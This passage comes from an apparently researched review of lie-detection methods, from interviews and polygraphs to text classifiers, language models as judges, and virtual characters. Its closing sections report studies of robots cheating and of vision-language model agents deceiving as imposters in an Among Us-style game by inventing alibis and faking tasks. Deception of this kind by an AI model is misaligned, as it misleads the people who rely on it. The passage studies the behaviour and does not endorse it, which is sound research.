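4. The interviewer makes the evidence more precise and its source stronger, ending with the footage, the place and the time.

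Someone who had collected the package for an ordinary reason would probably mention it early. A guilty suspect is more likely to leave out the station or deny having been there, and so contradict the footage. When the interviewer hints at the evidence, the suspect may admit to visiting the station but not to collecting a package, and then change the story again when shown the footage. The interviewer can therefore check the suspect's statements against the evidence and against each other.

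A meta-analysis of eight studies found that liars' statements were less consistent with the evidence than honest people's, by slightly more than one standard deviation (*d* = 1.06). Brennen and Magnussen report an effect of 1.72 from a later analysis, *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*. They consider this the most promising method for human interviewers, partly because several of the studies used police officers. However, most of the research comes from one group of collaborators, and the suspects were usually participants in mock crimes.

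Innocent people also contradict the evidence sometimes, because they forget things or think them irrelevant. Brennen and Magnussen therefore treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of guilt. The method works only with reliable evidence from another source, and it takes too much work to use on airport passengers.

### Scoring what people say

Other methods leave the interview largely unchanged and analyse the statement afterwards. Criteria-based content analysis originated in child sexual abuse trials, where the only evidence is often a child's word against an adult's. Building on earlier Swedish and German work, the psychologists Günter Köhnken and Max Steller compiled 19 criteria that should be more common in truthful accounts. Thirteen cover features that are supposedly hard to invent, such as events told out of order, details of time and place, and unexpected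 complications. Others cover features that liars avoid because they sound suspicious, such as correcting oneself without being asked.

An expert scores a written statement on each criterion, and researchers usually add up the scores. Vrij and colleagues report that truth-tellers scored higher than liars by *d* = 0.55 in 39 studies of adults and by 0.78 in 22 studies of children. The total score separated truth-tellers from liars better than any single criterion did.

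Reality monitoring uses a shorter list based on a theory of memory. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 that memories of real events contain more sensory detail and more information about place and time, while memories of imagined events contain more reasoning, such as "I must have had my coat on, as it was very cold". Coders count these details. Across 40 studies, the total score distinguished truths from lies about as well as content analysis did in adults (*d* = 0.55).

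The theory behind reality monitoring may not fully explain this result. In one experiment, all participants carried out the same mission, but the liars were told to lie only about why they had done it. Interviewers never asked why, so the liars could truthfully describe everything they did. They still gave fewer details than the truth-tellers. They had real memories to draw on but apparently preferred to say less. An honest person who is shy or distrusts the police might also say less.

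*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) puts the accuracy of content analysis at about 70%, compared with 54% for unaided people. The 70% figure is probably too high. A meta-analysis found an effect of 1.01, which corresponds to about 69%, but the same researchers later allowed for research bias and got 0.74, or about 64%. The studies of adults above correspond to about 61%.

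Much of the problem comes from choosing the cut-off after seeing the scores. Researchers who pick the score that best separates liars from truth-tellers in their own sample are partly fitting chance features of that sample, and an examiner judging a new statement cannot choose a cut-off this way. Brennen and Magnussen cite an estimate that confusing this best-case separation with the accuracy people achieve has inflated reported accuracy by about 12 percentage points, so a reported 70% would fall to about 58%.

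Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Even with an optimistic effect size, catching 95% of lies would mean flagging 75% of truths as lies. Reducing false alarms to 1% would mean catching fewer than 9% of lies. The researchers who calculated this still thought the method had potential in court, arguing that it was about as good as eyewitnesses' recognition of faces. Brennen and Magnussen reply that mistaken recognition of strangers often contributes to wrongful convictions.

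Courts in several Western European countries nevertheless accept assessments that include content analysis. Older children score higher than younger ones, and good interviewers elicit better statements, so the expert has to adjust for both. No formula determines the size of the adjustment, and experts in Sweden sometimes disagreed about it. Police forces, armies and secret services more often use a rival method called Scientific Content Analysis, but laboratory studies have found no evidence that it works. Its supporters cite a field study with 85% accuracy, but the researcher in most cases didn't know whether the suspect had lied.

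In the verifiability approach, coders count only details that someone could check, such as activities that involved a named person or left traces like phone records, photographs or receipts. A detailed story sounds more credible but also gives investigators more to disprove. Liars can get around this by adding details that nobody can verify. "I was alone in my kitchen" is hard to check, but if someone says "I was on the number 25 bus", camera footage or a ticket record may show whether it is true.

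Liars give fewer checkable details than honest people, but they don't give more uncheckable ones, contrary to what the theory's developers expected. Loconte and colleagues convert the result of one meta-analysis of verifiable details into an accuracy of 59.7%. The difference in checkable details is larger if the interviewer first asks people to include details that the police can check. An honest person can then name a witness, while a liar has to refuse or risk giving a detail that the police could disprove.

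Many of these studies were small, and the approach's developers took part in many of those with the largest effects. No field study has tested the approach. It also has no agreed cut-off, so an officer who counts four checkable details in a statement doesn't know whether four is too few. Vrij and other proponents acknowledge in *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* that the total number of details of all kinds is unsuitable for detecting lies in practice, even though it is the most diagnostic verbal cue, partly because interviewers can't count details as they listen.

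The effect sizes (*d*) that Vrij and colleagues report are easier to compare when converted to the percentage of statements classified correctly. If scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, and half the statements are lies, a cut-off halfway between the two averages classifies a share Φ(*d*/2) of statements correctly. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

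| What the method measures | Effect size | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Content criteria, adults | 0.55 | 61% |
| Content criteria, children | 0.78 | 65% |
| Reality monitoring | 0.55 | 61% |
| Checkable details | 0.42 | 58% |
| Checkable details, after a request for them | 0.80 | 66% |
| Consistency with withheld evidence | 1.06 | 70% |

All of these methods are more accurate than unaided judgment, but none is accurate enough to justify a conviction. The same is true of software that scores statements, which Loconte and colleagues find is about as accurate as the best results for manual methods.

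### The comparison-question polygraph

A polygraph records sweating, breathing and heart activity. None of these has a pattern that occurs only when someone lies, so examiners compare a person's reactions to different questions. In the comparison-question test, the relevant questions are about the crime, such as "Did you take the money from the safe?" The comparison questions are about vague misdeeds that nearly everyone has committed, such as "Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?" The examiner expects a guilty suspect to react more to the relevant questions, and an innocent suspect, who can truthfully deny the theft, to worry more about the comparison questions.

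The test can misjudge innocent people, because an innocent suspect knows which question could lead to prison and may react to it as strongly as a thief would. Vrij, Fisher and colleagues (2009), in *Increasing Cognitive Load in Interviews to Detect Deceit*, note that the test relies on liars being afraid of detection, but truth-tellers can be afraid of not being believed. A calm liar may pass, and so may one who secretly bites their tongue during the comparison questions to make their reactions to them larger.

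*Validity of the Reaction Time Concealed Information Test in a Prison Sample* describes the comparison-question test as the most widely used deception test among police and secret services, although scientists have criticised its controls and its high rate of false positives. Examiners choose their own questions and set the emotional tone, so two examiners may in effect give different tests. The National Research Council thought this limited the accuracy examiners could consistently achieve. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar revisited the council's conclusions in 2019 and, according to Brennen and Magnussen, found that the evidence was still weak and that the test's supporters consistently interpreted it too favourably.

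### Testing for knowledge

The concealed information test uses much the same equipment, but it tests whether a suspect recognises details that only someone involved in the crime should know, not whether they are lying. The psychologist David Lykken, an early critic of the comparison-question test, called it the guilty knowledge test. An examiner might ask what colour the stolen bag was, then name several colours, including the true one. A person who saw the bag should react most strongly to the true colour, while an innocent person should find all the colours equally plausible.

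This makes it possible to calculate the risk to an innocent person in advance. With five options, an innocent person has a one in five chance of reacting most to the right one. With five such questions, the probability of doing so every time is

(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125, or about 0.03%.

An examiner who required a perfect score would miss many guilty people, because even someone who knows the answers won't react most strongly to the right option every time. If a guilty suspect reacts most strongly to it on 80% of questions, the possible cut-offs compare as follows.

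| Right options needed to fail, out of five | Innocent people who fail | Guilty people who fail |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.03% | 33% |
| At least four | 0.7% | 74% |
| At least three | 5.8% | 94% |

The 80% figure is hypothetical, but the figures for innocent people follow from the test's design, provided the options are equally plausible and reactions to one question don't affect reactions to the next. They no longer hold if details of the crime leak. If an innocent suspect has read two of the answers in a newspaper and reacts to both, the chance of a perfect score rises from 1 in 3,125 to 1 in 125. An innocent witness to the crime would also fail, because the test can't show how someone learned the details.

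In the laboratory, the Concealed Information Test does much better than verbal methods. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes a meta-analysis of 80 studies with 5,198 participants. The average effect size for skin conductance, a measure of sweating, was 1.55 overall and 2.1 in studies that used mock crimes. A later meta-analysis found effect sizes of 1.11 for breathing and 0.89 for heart rate. According to *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test*, the tests on average identified 83% of people who had the knowledge and wrongly flagged 4% of those who did not. At those rates, if 5% of the people tested had the knowledge, about half of those flagged would have it.

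Guilty suspects can still use countermeasures, such as producing a strong reaction to a false option to hide that they recognise the right one. Researchers have also tested people mostly in laboratories, where participants remember the details because the experiment has just drawn attention to them. Real offenders may remember less, since a burglar in a hurry, for example, may never notice the colour of a bag.

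*The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012) reports that the Japanese police use the test widely but investigators elsewhere seldom do. Even in Japan, courts give its results limited weight. The test requires several details of the crime that the police know, the culprit is likely to remember, and no innocent suspect has heard.

Researchers have tried to relax the first of these requirements by using the test to learn something the examiner does not know, such as the target of a planned attack. In *Detecting Concealed Information from Groups Using a Dynamic Questioning Approach*, examiners measured the reactions of several group members at once and used them to choose the next question. They found the exact location in 35% of groups, named a wrong one in 20% and reached no decision in 45%. All of the wrong answers had the right country,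 and half had the right city.

Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, showed 81 people a map with a moving dot. When the dot passed the planned target, people who knew the location breathed less and sweated more, while the others did not. A test used to search for an unknown answer loses some of the protection that makes the ordinary concealed information test attractive, because the examiner can't check in advance which answer is right.

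### Looking for lies in the brain

When researchers average many people's brain scans, lying is associated with more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex involved in controlling thought and behaviour. This fits the theory that lying takes effort, but honest people also need these regions to recall something difficult or answer carefully. Brain imaging may therefore not measure lying any more directly than sweat or breathing does.

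Differences between group averages may also be too small to identify one liar. The signal from a single answer is hard to separate from other brain activity, and Vrij and colleagues estimate that reducing this noise would take tens of similar events. An investigator can't ask a suspect to repeat the same lie dozens of times in a normal conversation. Vrij and colleagues therefore suggest using brain research to improve interviews, for example by finding which second task interferes most with lying. Brennen and Magnussen cite a 2021 review of physiological and neuroscientific technologies, which found none that gave reliable and valid results.

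Measures of brain activity are more promising when they test for recognition. Researchers have used the P300, an electrical response recorded from the scalp, in concealed information tests since the 1980s, and it did well in the later meta-analysis. Here too, the examiner compares the response to a meaningful detail with responses to plausible alternatives, and doesn't have to identify a brain state unique to lying.

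### Evidence instead of demeanour

The choice of question matters more than the choice of instrument. Examiners may record the same sweating in a comparison-question test and a concealed-information test, but only in the concealed-information test do they know how an innocent person should respond. Tests that infer lying from fear or mental effort lack this standard, because honest people can also be frightened or struggle to remember.

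Verbal methods show a similar pattern. Vrij and colleagues observe that effects are largest when the interviewer has evidence, smaller when the interviewee might supply some, and smallest when the interviewer can judge only the quality of the story. They caution that researchers test these methods on different kinds of events. Researchers design experiments on the strategic use of evidence to give the interviewer something incriminating to hold back, while participants in other experiments often describe trips or events of their own choosing, which may contain few complications. A fairer comparison would use the same events for every method.

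Even without that comparison, contradictions have a practical advantage over a low score for detail, because an investigator can check a contradiction against camera footage, a ticket or another witness. There is no comparable way to check whether someone gave too few details because they were lying. Classifying suspects by consistency alone would still be wrong about 30% of the time on the estimate above. The investigator must also already know something specific about the event. An employer screening staff for a spy who may not exist has no such evidence to withhold or known incident to ask about.

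## Can software detect human lies?

Interviews take time, and the best interview methods require evidence that the interviewer can withhold from the person being questioned. A program that analyzes only text could screen thousands of insurance claims or hotel reviews that nobody will investigate individually. In published tests, such programs classify about three-quarters of statements correctly, far more than unaided people do. But many researchers can't be sure which statements in their data were lies, and accuracy falls when a program is used on statements unlike those it was trained on.

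### How a text classifier works

In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) built a typical classifier. They asked people online about their most significant activity outside work in the coming week. Some described their own plans, while others had to pretend that a stranger's plan, such as attending a brother's wedding, was theirs. This produced 1,640 statements labelled as truths or lies.

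A classifier works on numbers, so the researchers converted each statement into a list of 93 numbers using Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that measures how much of a text falls into categories such as pronouns or emotion words. Other researchers count individual words and short phrases. Newer systems use a neural network to convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

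The classifier then learns which combinations of numbers go with lies. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the estimated probability that a statement with features *x*₁ to *xₙ* is a lie is

*P*(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *wₙxₙ*))

Training finds the weights *w* that best fit the labelled examples. For instance, if liars in the sample mention fewer places, the number of places gets a negative weight. Kleinberg and Verschuere instead used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features.

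They trained the classifier on 80% of the statements and tested it on the other 327. It classified 69% correctly, identifying 76% of the lies and 60% of the truths. Testing on unseen statements helps rule out the possibility that the classifier merely memorised its examples. But these statements were answers to the same question on the same website as the training statements, so we can't tell from this test whether the classifier would work on, say, an insurance claim.

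### Twenty-five years of results

Loconte and colleagues gathered 289 reports on such classifiers, covering 6,136 models and 25 years of research. They pooled the results of 3,653 models tested on 97 datasets. Average accuracy was 74.4% for equal numbers of lies and truths (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). Older dictionary methods that used one cue at a time were about 55% accurate.

In datasets with more truths than lies, or the reverse, the models could have gained more accuracy by favouring the more common kind. Where nine statements in ten were of one kind, their predicted accuracy was 83.6%, while a program that always gave the more common answer would score 90%.

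Loconte and colleagues also estimated how accuracy varied with each design choice when the others stayed the same.

| Design choice | Compared with | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Data from online experiments | Offline experiments | +18.5 |
| Labels that assume participants followed instructions | Labels that someone can verify | +5.7 |
| Labels inferred from indirect evidence, such as court decisions | Labels that someone can verify | −5.2 |
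| Embeddings | Word categories and similar features | +1.5 |
| Transformer models such as BERT | Simple statistical models | +3.5 |
| Large language models | Simple statistical models | −1.2 |
| Test on a different dataset | Test within the same dataset | −4.7 |

How researchers collected and labelled the statements generally affected accuracy more than how sophisticated the model was. Online studies may do better because they give a classifier more statements to learn from. A typical offline experiment supplied only 277.

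Only about 12% of the reports used verifiable labels for which statements were true or false, for example by having participants describe a video that the researchers had also seen. In another 38%, researchers trusted participants to lie or tell the truth as instructed. In about a quarter, researchers inferred the labels, sometimes from human raters' impressions. Since people can barely tell lies from truths, a classifier trained on their impressions mostly learns which statements sound dishonest to people.

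The analysis predicted an accuracy of 12.8% for labels inferred in this weaker way. Reversing the answers of a classifier that bad would make it right about 87% of the time. Loconte and colleagues warn that such labels occur almost entirely in material collected from websites, so they couldn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the source. The other differences in the table may also partly reflect which datasets researchers combined with which methods.

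Researchers tested fewer than a quarter of the models on an independent dataset. The average loss was 4.7 points, but some models failed completely. In earlier studies that Loconte and colleagues cite, classifiers that could detect lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about intentions.

The poor results for large language models come from only 12 reports, and in most of them researchers simply asked the model for a verdict, whereas the simpler models had been trained on labelled lies, often from the same dataset as the test. BERT, an earlier and smaller language model that researchers usually train further on labelled examples, did somewhat better than the simpler models.

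### Is there a ceiling?

Loconte and colleagues argue that accuracy in detecting lies from language has reached a ceiling of 70% to 75%. Decades of progress in language technology have barely raised it, and studies report average accuracy of about 70% for manual content analysis and 71% for cognitive-load interviewing. Lies and truths may read too much alike, or the datasets may be limiting accuracy. Loconte and colleagues put more weight on the datasets and doubt that the field will do better without changing how it works.

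Cut-offs chosen afterwards and formulas fitted to the data probably inflated those two averages. Their agreement with manual methods is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and their closeness to 74% may be partly a coincidence.

Individual results can also exceed the average. Loconte and colleagues' average is 1.07 on the log-odds scale, and their estimates imply a standard deviation of about 0.92 across datasets and reports. On those figures, 95% of new results would fall between 33% and 95% accuracy.

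Many of the highest scores probably reflect something other than lying. A quarter of the reports used a collection of hotel reviews, with genuine ones from TripAdvisor and fake ones by paid online workers. Kleinberg and Verschuere cite a classifier that reached about 95% on hotel reviews, but they point out that the writers of fake reviews had typically never been to the hotel. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting who knew the hotel, or which website a review came from.

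Wrong labels can make a classifier look less accurate than it is. Suppose it classifies a share *a* of statements correctly, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. Its measured accuracy is then *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. If it is right 80% of the time but one label in ten is wrong, it will score 74%, and a more powerful model trained and tested on the same labels may seem to have reached the limit of possible accuracy. Some labels are likely to be wrong even when participants follow instructions, because people add false details to true stories and borrow real experiences for their lies.

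There must still be a limit to what text alone can reveal, since a liar and an honest person can write the same sentence. When half the statements are lies, no classifier can be right more often than (1 + *D*)/2, where *D* is the total variation distance between the statements of liars and truth-tellers. It ranges from 0 if the two are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. If the highest possible accuracy were 75%, *D* would be 0.5. But *D* depends on who is lying, what about and how much they have to say. An interviewer can increase it by asking for checkable details, so a limit found in hotel reviews wouldn't apply to police interviews.

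The figure of 70% to 75% therefore reflects the existing studies more than any limit in language itself. Better datasets could raise it by removing wrong labels or lower it by removing accidental clues. To find out, researchers would need many statements with verifiable labels, written in the same place by liars and truth-tellers with the same knowledge. If accuracy on new datasets like these stopped rising as training data grew, the limit would more likely come from language. Loconte and colleagues propose combining existing collections into one large multilingual corpus, which would add size and variety but also keep any wrong labels.

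### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can judge whether a statement is a lie without training on labelled lies. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) reviews the early attempts. In 2024, Markowitz and Hancock found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard were about as accurate as people but judged almost every statement true, even when the prompt encouraged suspicion. In 2025, Markowitz and Levine found that Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to believe people describing their friends and disbelieve people questioned about cheating. Asking it to judge as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

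Miah and colleagues (2025) reported that language models distinguished lies from truths with nearly 80% accuracy in courtroom testimony, but did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. The models did better when the prompt included labelled examples of lies and truths.

Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested whether access to the research literature would help language models detect lies. They collected 50 works on seven theories and approaches, asking the theorists to choose them where possible, and divided the text into 5,808 passages. For each statement, a search program found the six most relevant passages on one theory and added them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A baseline version of the prompt omitted the passages. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) judged 700 statements from five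 datasets, making 39,200 judgments in all.

Accuracy was 54.5% with the passages and 54.6% without them. The baseline prompts still contained the core principles of each theory, so this result shows that the passages added nothing to a summary, but not whether the theories themselves improve accuracy.

The choice of theory did change how readily the models believed people.

| Theory or approach in the prompt | Statements judged true | Truths judged correctly | Lies judged correctly | Balanced accuracy |
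|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | 47% | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Verifiability approach | 32% | 39% | 78% | 59% |
| Leakage | 56% | 58% | 47% | 52% |
| Four-factor theory | 58% | 60% | 44% | 52% |
| Truth-default theory | 88% | 89% | 13% | 51% |
| Information manipulation theory | 68% | 68% | 31% | 49% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | 59% | 58% | 40% | 49% |

The models had their second-highest ordinary accuracy, 58%, with Levine's own truth-default theory. (Levine didn't build the retrieval systems or calculate the results.) But about 59% of the statements were true, so a judge who believed every statement would have scored higher than the models did with any of the seven theories. The models' balanced accuracy with truth-default theory was close to chance.

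The two approaches that did best both look for detail. They did particularly well on hotel reviews, with more than 70% accuracy in the baseline version, but detail in a hotel review may simply show that the writer had visited the hotel. On opinions about friends, looking for details and complications was only 52% accurate.

The experiment was not a fair test of some of the theories. Leakage theory is largely about faces and bodies, but the models received only text. According to truth-default theory, people should seek evidence or a confession, and the models could do neither. GPT-4o and Llama 3 also date from 2024, so newer models might do better.

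### Faces, voices and video

Software still often misjudges whether people are lying when it can analyze their faces and voices. *DeceptionX* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to detect lies in video with sound. The model was right about 70% of the time on game-show clips and 61% on each of two laboratory datasets. Its average accuracy fell to 57% when it was trained on two of these three datasets and tested on the third. Without special training, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o scored about 60% on the game shows and between 50% and 53% on the laboratory recordings.

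DeceptionX also explains its verdicts by citing signs such as micro-expressions or a trembling voice. Zhang and colleagues graded these explanations by how closely they matched reference descriptions, which language models had written with human help. A close match doesn't show that the cited signs had anything to do with lying, and a fluent explanation could make an unreliable verdict more persuasive.

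Researchers often use clips from courtrooms and game shows because people there lie outside a laboratory. The best-known courtroom dataset has only 121 clips, so if a researcher holds back a fifth of them for testing, each clip changes the accuracy by about four percentage points. The labels rely on trial outcomes, so a wrongful conviction can cause an honest denial to be labeled a lie. Game-show contestants lie because the rules require it, and they risk little if caught. In one game-show dataset, *Box of Lies*, 862 of the 1,049 clips are deceptive, so a program that always answered "lie" would be right 82% of the time.

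Deceivers can also exploit what observers expect to see. Zhou, Jenkins and Zhu (2023), in *An Honest Joker reveals stereotypical beliefs about the face of deception*, used software to measure the facial movements of 40 students in a card game. Each student claimed that a card was safe while telling the plain truth, lying, or attempting a double bluff (telling the truth while trying to look dishonest). In the double bluff, their expressions were more intense and included stereotyped signs of lying, such as looking away. These signs differed from their expressions when they lied. Software that looked for the stereotype might therefore flag the true statements and miss the false ones.

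### What people do with a lie detector

Few people would want a program to decide alone whether a suspect or a traveller is lying, so the usual proposal is to have a person review its verdict. Kleinberg and Verschuere hoped that people would notice things their classifier could not, such as a visitor's plan to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which has no Underground station.

People who could freely overrule the classifier were right only 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the classifier alone and 50% for people without its help. Those who could overrule it caught 25% of lies, while the classifier had caught 76%. When people could move its estimate by no more than 10 points on a 100-point scale, accuracy was 67%. Even in borderline cases, where the classifier put the probability of a lie between 40% and 60%, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 55% for people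 who could overrule it.

In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 373 people saw verdicts from a fictitious lie-detection program that was right either 89% or 54% of the time. They didn't know how accurate it was. They followed the better program more closely, but their adjustments to its scores still lowered the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.76. Adjustments to the weaker program's scores made no significant difference.

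Participants changed the program's scores most when it was most confident that someone was lying. The scale may explain part of this, because a score near one end leaves more room to move towards the other, but not all of it, because participants changed confident "truthful" scores no more than less confident ones. Participants who thought they were better than the program at detecting lies also changed its scores more.

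Whether overruling the classifier does harm depends partly on how common lies are. If 5% of statements were lies and people behaved as they did in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, their accuracy would be about 73%, compared with 61% for the classifier alone, because they would accuse fewer honest people. But only about 5% of their accusations would be right, which is no better than accusing people at random, compared with 9% of the classifier's.

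A lie detector can also make people more willing to accuse. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,040 people to judge one statement each. Participants knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Some had no help, some automatically saw the verdict of a program that was 67% accurate, and others could buy the program's verdict for five pence.

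| Access to the program | Share who accused the writer of lying |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Saw the verdict automatically | 30% |
| Could buy the verdict but didn't | 20% |
| Bought the verdict | 58% |

People who automatically saw the program's verdict were right 56% of the time, compared with 46% for those without the program. They would have done even better by always following it, but they accepted only 40% of its accusations, while people who had paid for a verdict accepted 85%.

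To check whether the buyers might have been more suspicious to begin with, von Schenk and colleagues let another group ask for the verdict but then told them it was unavailable. Those who had asked accused 28% of writers and those who had not asked accused 21%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Receiving the verdict therefore seems to have affected accusations more than wanting it did. von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people may feel less responsible for an accusation when a program makes it first, though buyers were also more likely to think the program detected lies better than they did. Buyers who followed the program were bound to make many accusations, because it labelled 64% of the statements as lies, including 47% of the true ones.

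## What changes when the liar or the interviewer is a virtual character?

An animated character or a robot feels no guilt and makes no involuntary facial movements, so it shows signs of lying only if someone programs it to. Researchers can therefore run experiments that are impossible with human liars, in which the same character says the same words with and without a particular cue. Engineers have also used characters as interviewers, which question travellers at borders while sensors record the answers.

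### A smile built to leak

In *Catch me if you can*, Rehm and André (2005) worked with Greta, an animated woman whose face they could control in detail. They started from the psychologist Paul Ekman's list of ways a false expression may differ from a felt one. The real emotion may appear in a micro-expression or show through a smile that only partly covers it. The false expression may also last too long or be stronger on one side. The software could not yet produce the cues that depend on timing, so Rehm and André built only the asymmetry and the smiles that partly covered the real emotion. When Greta hid disgust, she smiled more on the right side of her face, and her raised upper lip, half-closed eyelids and lowered brows showed traces of disgust.

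In the first experiment, two versions of Greta took turns praising ten popular films to 29 students, who thought they were testing the animation. One version smiled normally and the other leaked. 43% of the students thought "credible" fitted the normal Greta better, 14% chose the leaking one, and the rest saw no difference. The results for "trustworthy" were 32% and 14%. These differences were significant only at a lenient threshold (*p* < 0.1), and the students couldn't say what bothered them about the leaking version.

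Rehm and André concluded that the leaked emotion made the praise less believable, but they did not ask the students whether Greta was lying. The students may simply have disliked an odd smile, although they rated the animation of both versions about equally.

In the second experiment, twenty-four students played a dice game in pairs against a full-body Greta, with five euros for anyone who beat her. Each player rolls two dice in secret and has to announce a higher result than the previous player, truthfully or not. The next player either believes the announcement or demands to see the dice. The students knew that Greta might fail to hide her emotions, but not which signs to look for. They caught 72% of her lies when her face leaked emotions and 73% when it didn't. The rate of false accusations was 54% in both conditions.

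The students usually looked at Greta while she announced her roll, but the odds of the roll were a better clue than her face. The chance of rolling a double five or better is one in nine, so a player who announces a double five is probably lying. For less extreme announcements, where the odds were less helpful, the students caught 70% of the leaking Greta's lies and 53% of the other version's. This difference was not significant, because Greta told only 41 lies in the experiment.

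Greta spoke in a recorded human voice, and some of her lines included slips copied from real games, such as "I have 62, ehh 63". The students usually took such slips and hesitations as signs of lying, though they weren't intended as cues and both versions of Greta made them.

Endrass, Haering and colleagues (2014), in *Simulating Deceptive Cues of Joy in Humanoid Robots*, tried similar smiles on a robot with a silicone face. Ninety-six people watched videos and rated how happy the robot seemed. They rated clearly lopsided smiles as less happy than a full smile. But they rated smiles mixed with anger or surprise about as happy as the full smile, along with a smile that didn't reach the eyes, the textbook sign of a fake.

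Rehm and André made Greta smile crookedly when she lied, and could as easily have made her do so when she was honest, so none of this can show whether human liars smile crookedly. In *RoboLeaks*, Esposito, Rossi and colleagues propose giving robots cues that look involuntary, so that a robot telling a white lie seems more human and its lie is easier to detect. Their list of human cues includes avoiding the listener's gaze, which is popularly believed to be a sign of lying but has almost no relation to lying in people. If a robot were programmed to look away whenever it lied, the belief would be true of that robot but not of people.

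### Practising on virtual suspects

Designers can also use planted cues to train interviewers. *Virtual Humans with Secrets* describes two characters that Lane, Schneider and colleagues built for interview practice: Victor, who was near a bombing, and Amber, who witnessed a shooting. Each character had about 70 answers, each with a truthful and a deceptive version. The truthful Victor remembers cars screeching to a stop and people running towards the building, and admits that he may have misheard a conversation. The lying Victor says only that he thinks a few cars stopped. Trainees typed a question and chose the closest match from five suggestions. When an answer contained a new cue, a tutoring program explained it, for example that truthful people admit gaps in their memory more often than liars do.

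Lane and colleagues divided 105 psychology students into three equal groups. The first had a short introduction to the cues and then interviewed both characters. The second watched a slide show that explained the same cues with video examples, and the third did an unrelated task. All the students judged videos of real people giving true or false alibis, both before and after these activities. Accuracy improved by 0.65 standard deviations in the group that interviewed the characters and by 0.88 in the slide-show group, but hardly at all in the untrained group. The difference between the two kinds of training was not significant.

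The result is less discouraging for virtual humans than it looks, because the test resembled the slide show. The students watched recordings, so the test did not measure whether they had learned what to ask, which Victor and Amber were also meant to teach. The characters also made the same gestures whether they lied or not, so the students could learn only from their words. A fairer comparison would have the students question a real person afterwards.

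The improvement with real alibis suggests that at least some of the planted cues also occur in people. But the designers took those cues from the research literature, so any exaggeration there will carry over to the characters. Students' confidence also rose more after practising on the characters (0.66 standard deviations) than after the slide show (0.27). Confidence doesn't predict accuracy in detecting lies, so this could be a drawback.

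### Deceiving by movement

A robot can mislead people through its actions as well as its words. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, reviews 16 studies of robots deceiving people, with a total of 2,663 participants. The reviewers did not calculate an average effect because the studies measured such different things.

In one study, students played rock-paper-scissors against a robot that sometimes cheated. When it changed its gesture after seeing theirs, they called this cheating and said the robot wanted to win. When it announced the wrong winner, they more often thought it had malfunctioned. The students who thought so noticed the false statement but did not detect the deception, because they didn't think the robot intended to deceive them.

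Other tricks were harder to notice. In a game of speed, a robot referee sometimes manipulated the results so that everyone won about equally often, and players struggled to tell when. They became more suspicious when it switched from honest to manipulated results, but not less suspicious when it switched back. In another study, a robot pretended to be heading for one object and then turned to another. Exaggerated feints worked best at first, but people learned to expect them. A mixture of honest and misleading movements stayed unpredictable for longer.

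People found robots that feinted more entertaining but trusted them less. In a driving simulation, trust also fell when people learned that a robot had lied to them about police on the road, whichever apology it gave. Many of these studies took place at universities and used games, so they provide little evidence about a care robot that misleads the same person every day.

Esposito and colleagues argue that such robots are only instruments of deception, and that responsibility lies with the people who program them. This is less clear when nobody scripted an agent's individual lies. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models, which process images as well as text, play a version of the game *Among Us* in Minecraft's three-dimensional world. Two of the eight players are imposters who try to kill the others unseen. The other six, the crewmates, win by completing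 a set of tasks or voting out both imposters.

Ahn and colleagues identified 23 kinds of deceptive act, such as inventing an alibi or pretending to work on a task. Across 192 matches, the acts most strongly correlated with an imposter victory were killing when no witness was near (0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). The verbal act with the highest correlation was turning another player's words to the imposter's advantage (0.21).

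These correlations partly measure skill at the game, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge, because an imposter who kills more people without being seen is bound to win more often. Pretending to do a task is a clearer case of deception, but the results conflict. In the first experiment, faking tasks had almost no relation to winning (a correlation of −0.07). In the second, the three models that won most often as imposters faked tasks 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 for the three that won least. Six models are too few to show that faking tasks, rather than some other difference between the models, explains the wins.

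The honest agents were poor at identifying the imposters. Crewmates won 105 of the 192 matches, 98 by finishing their tasks and only 7 by voting out the imposters. All the agents also had a written record of where everyone had last been, which a robot in a real building would lack. In ten games in which imposters had to rely on their own view, they killed nobody.

The imposters' movements supported what they said, unlike Greta's face, which contradicted her words. Someone who read only the players' discussions would miss much of the deception. The language model that labelled the deceptive acts could also read the imposters' private notes explaining each move, which no other player could see.

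### Recognising fake recordings

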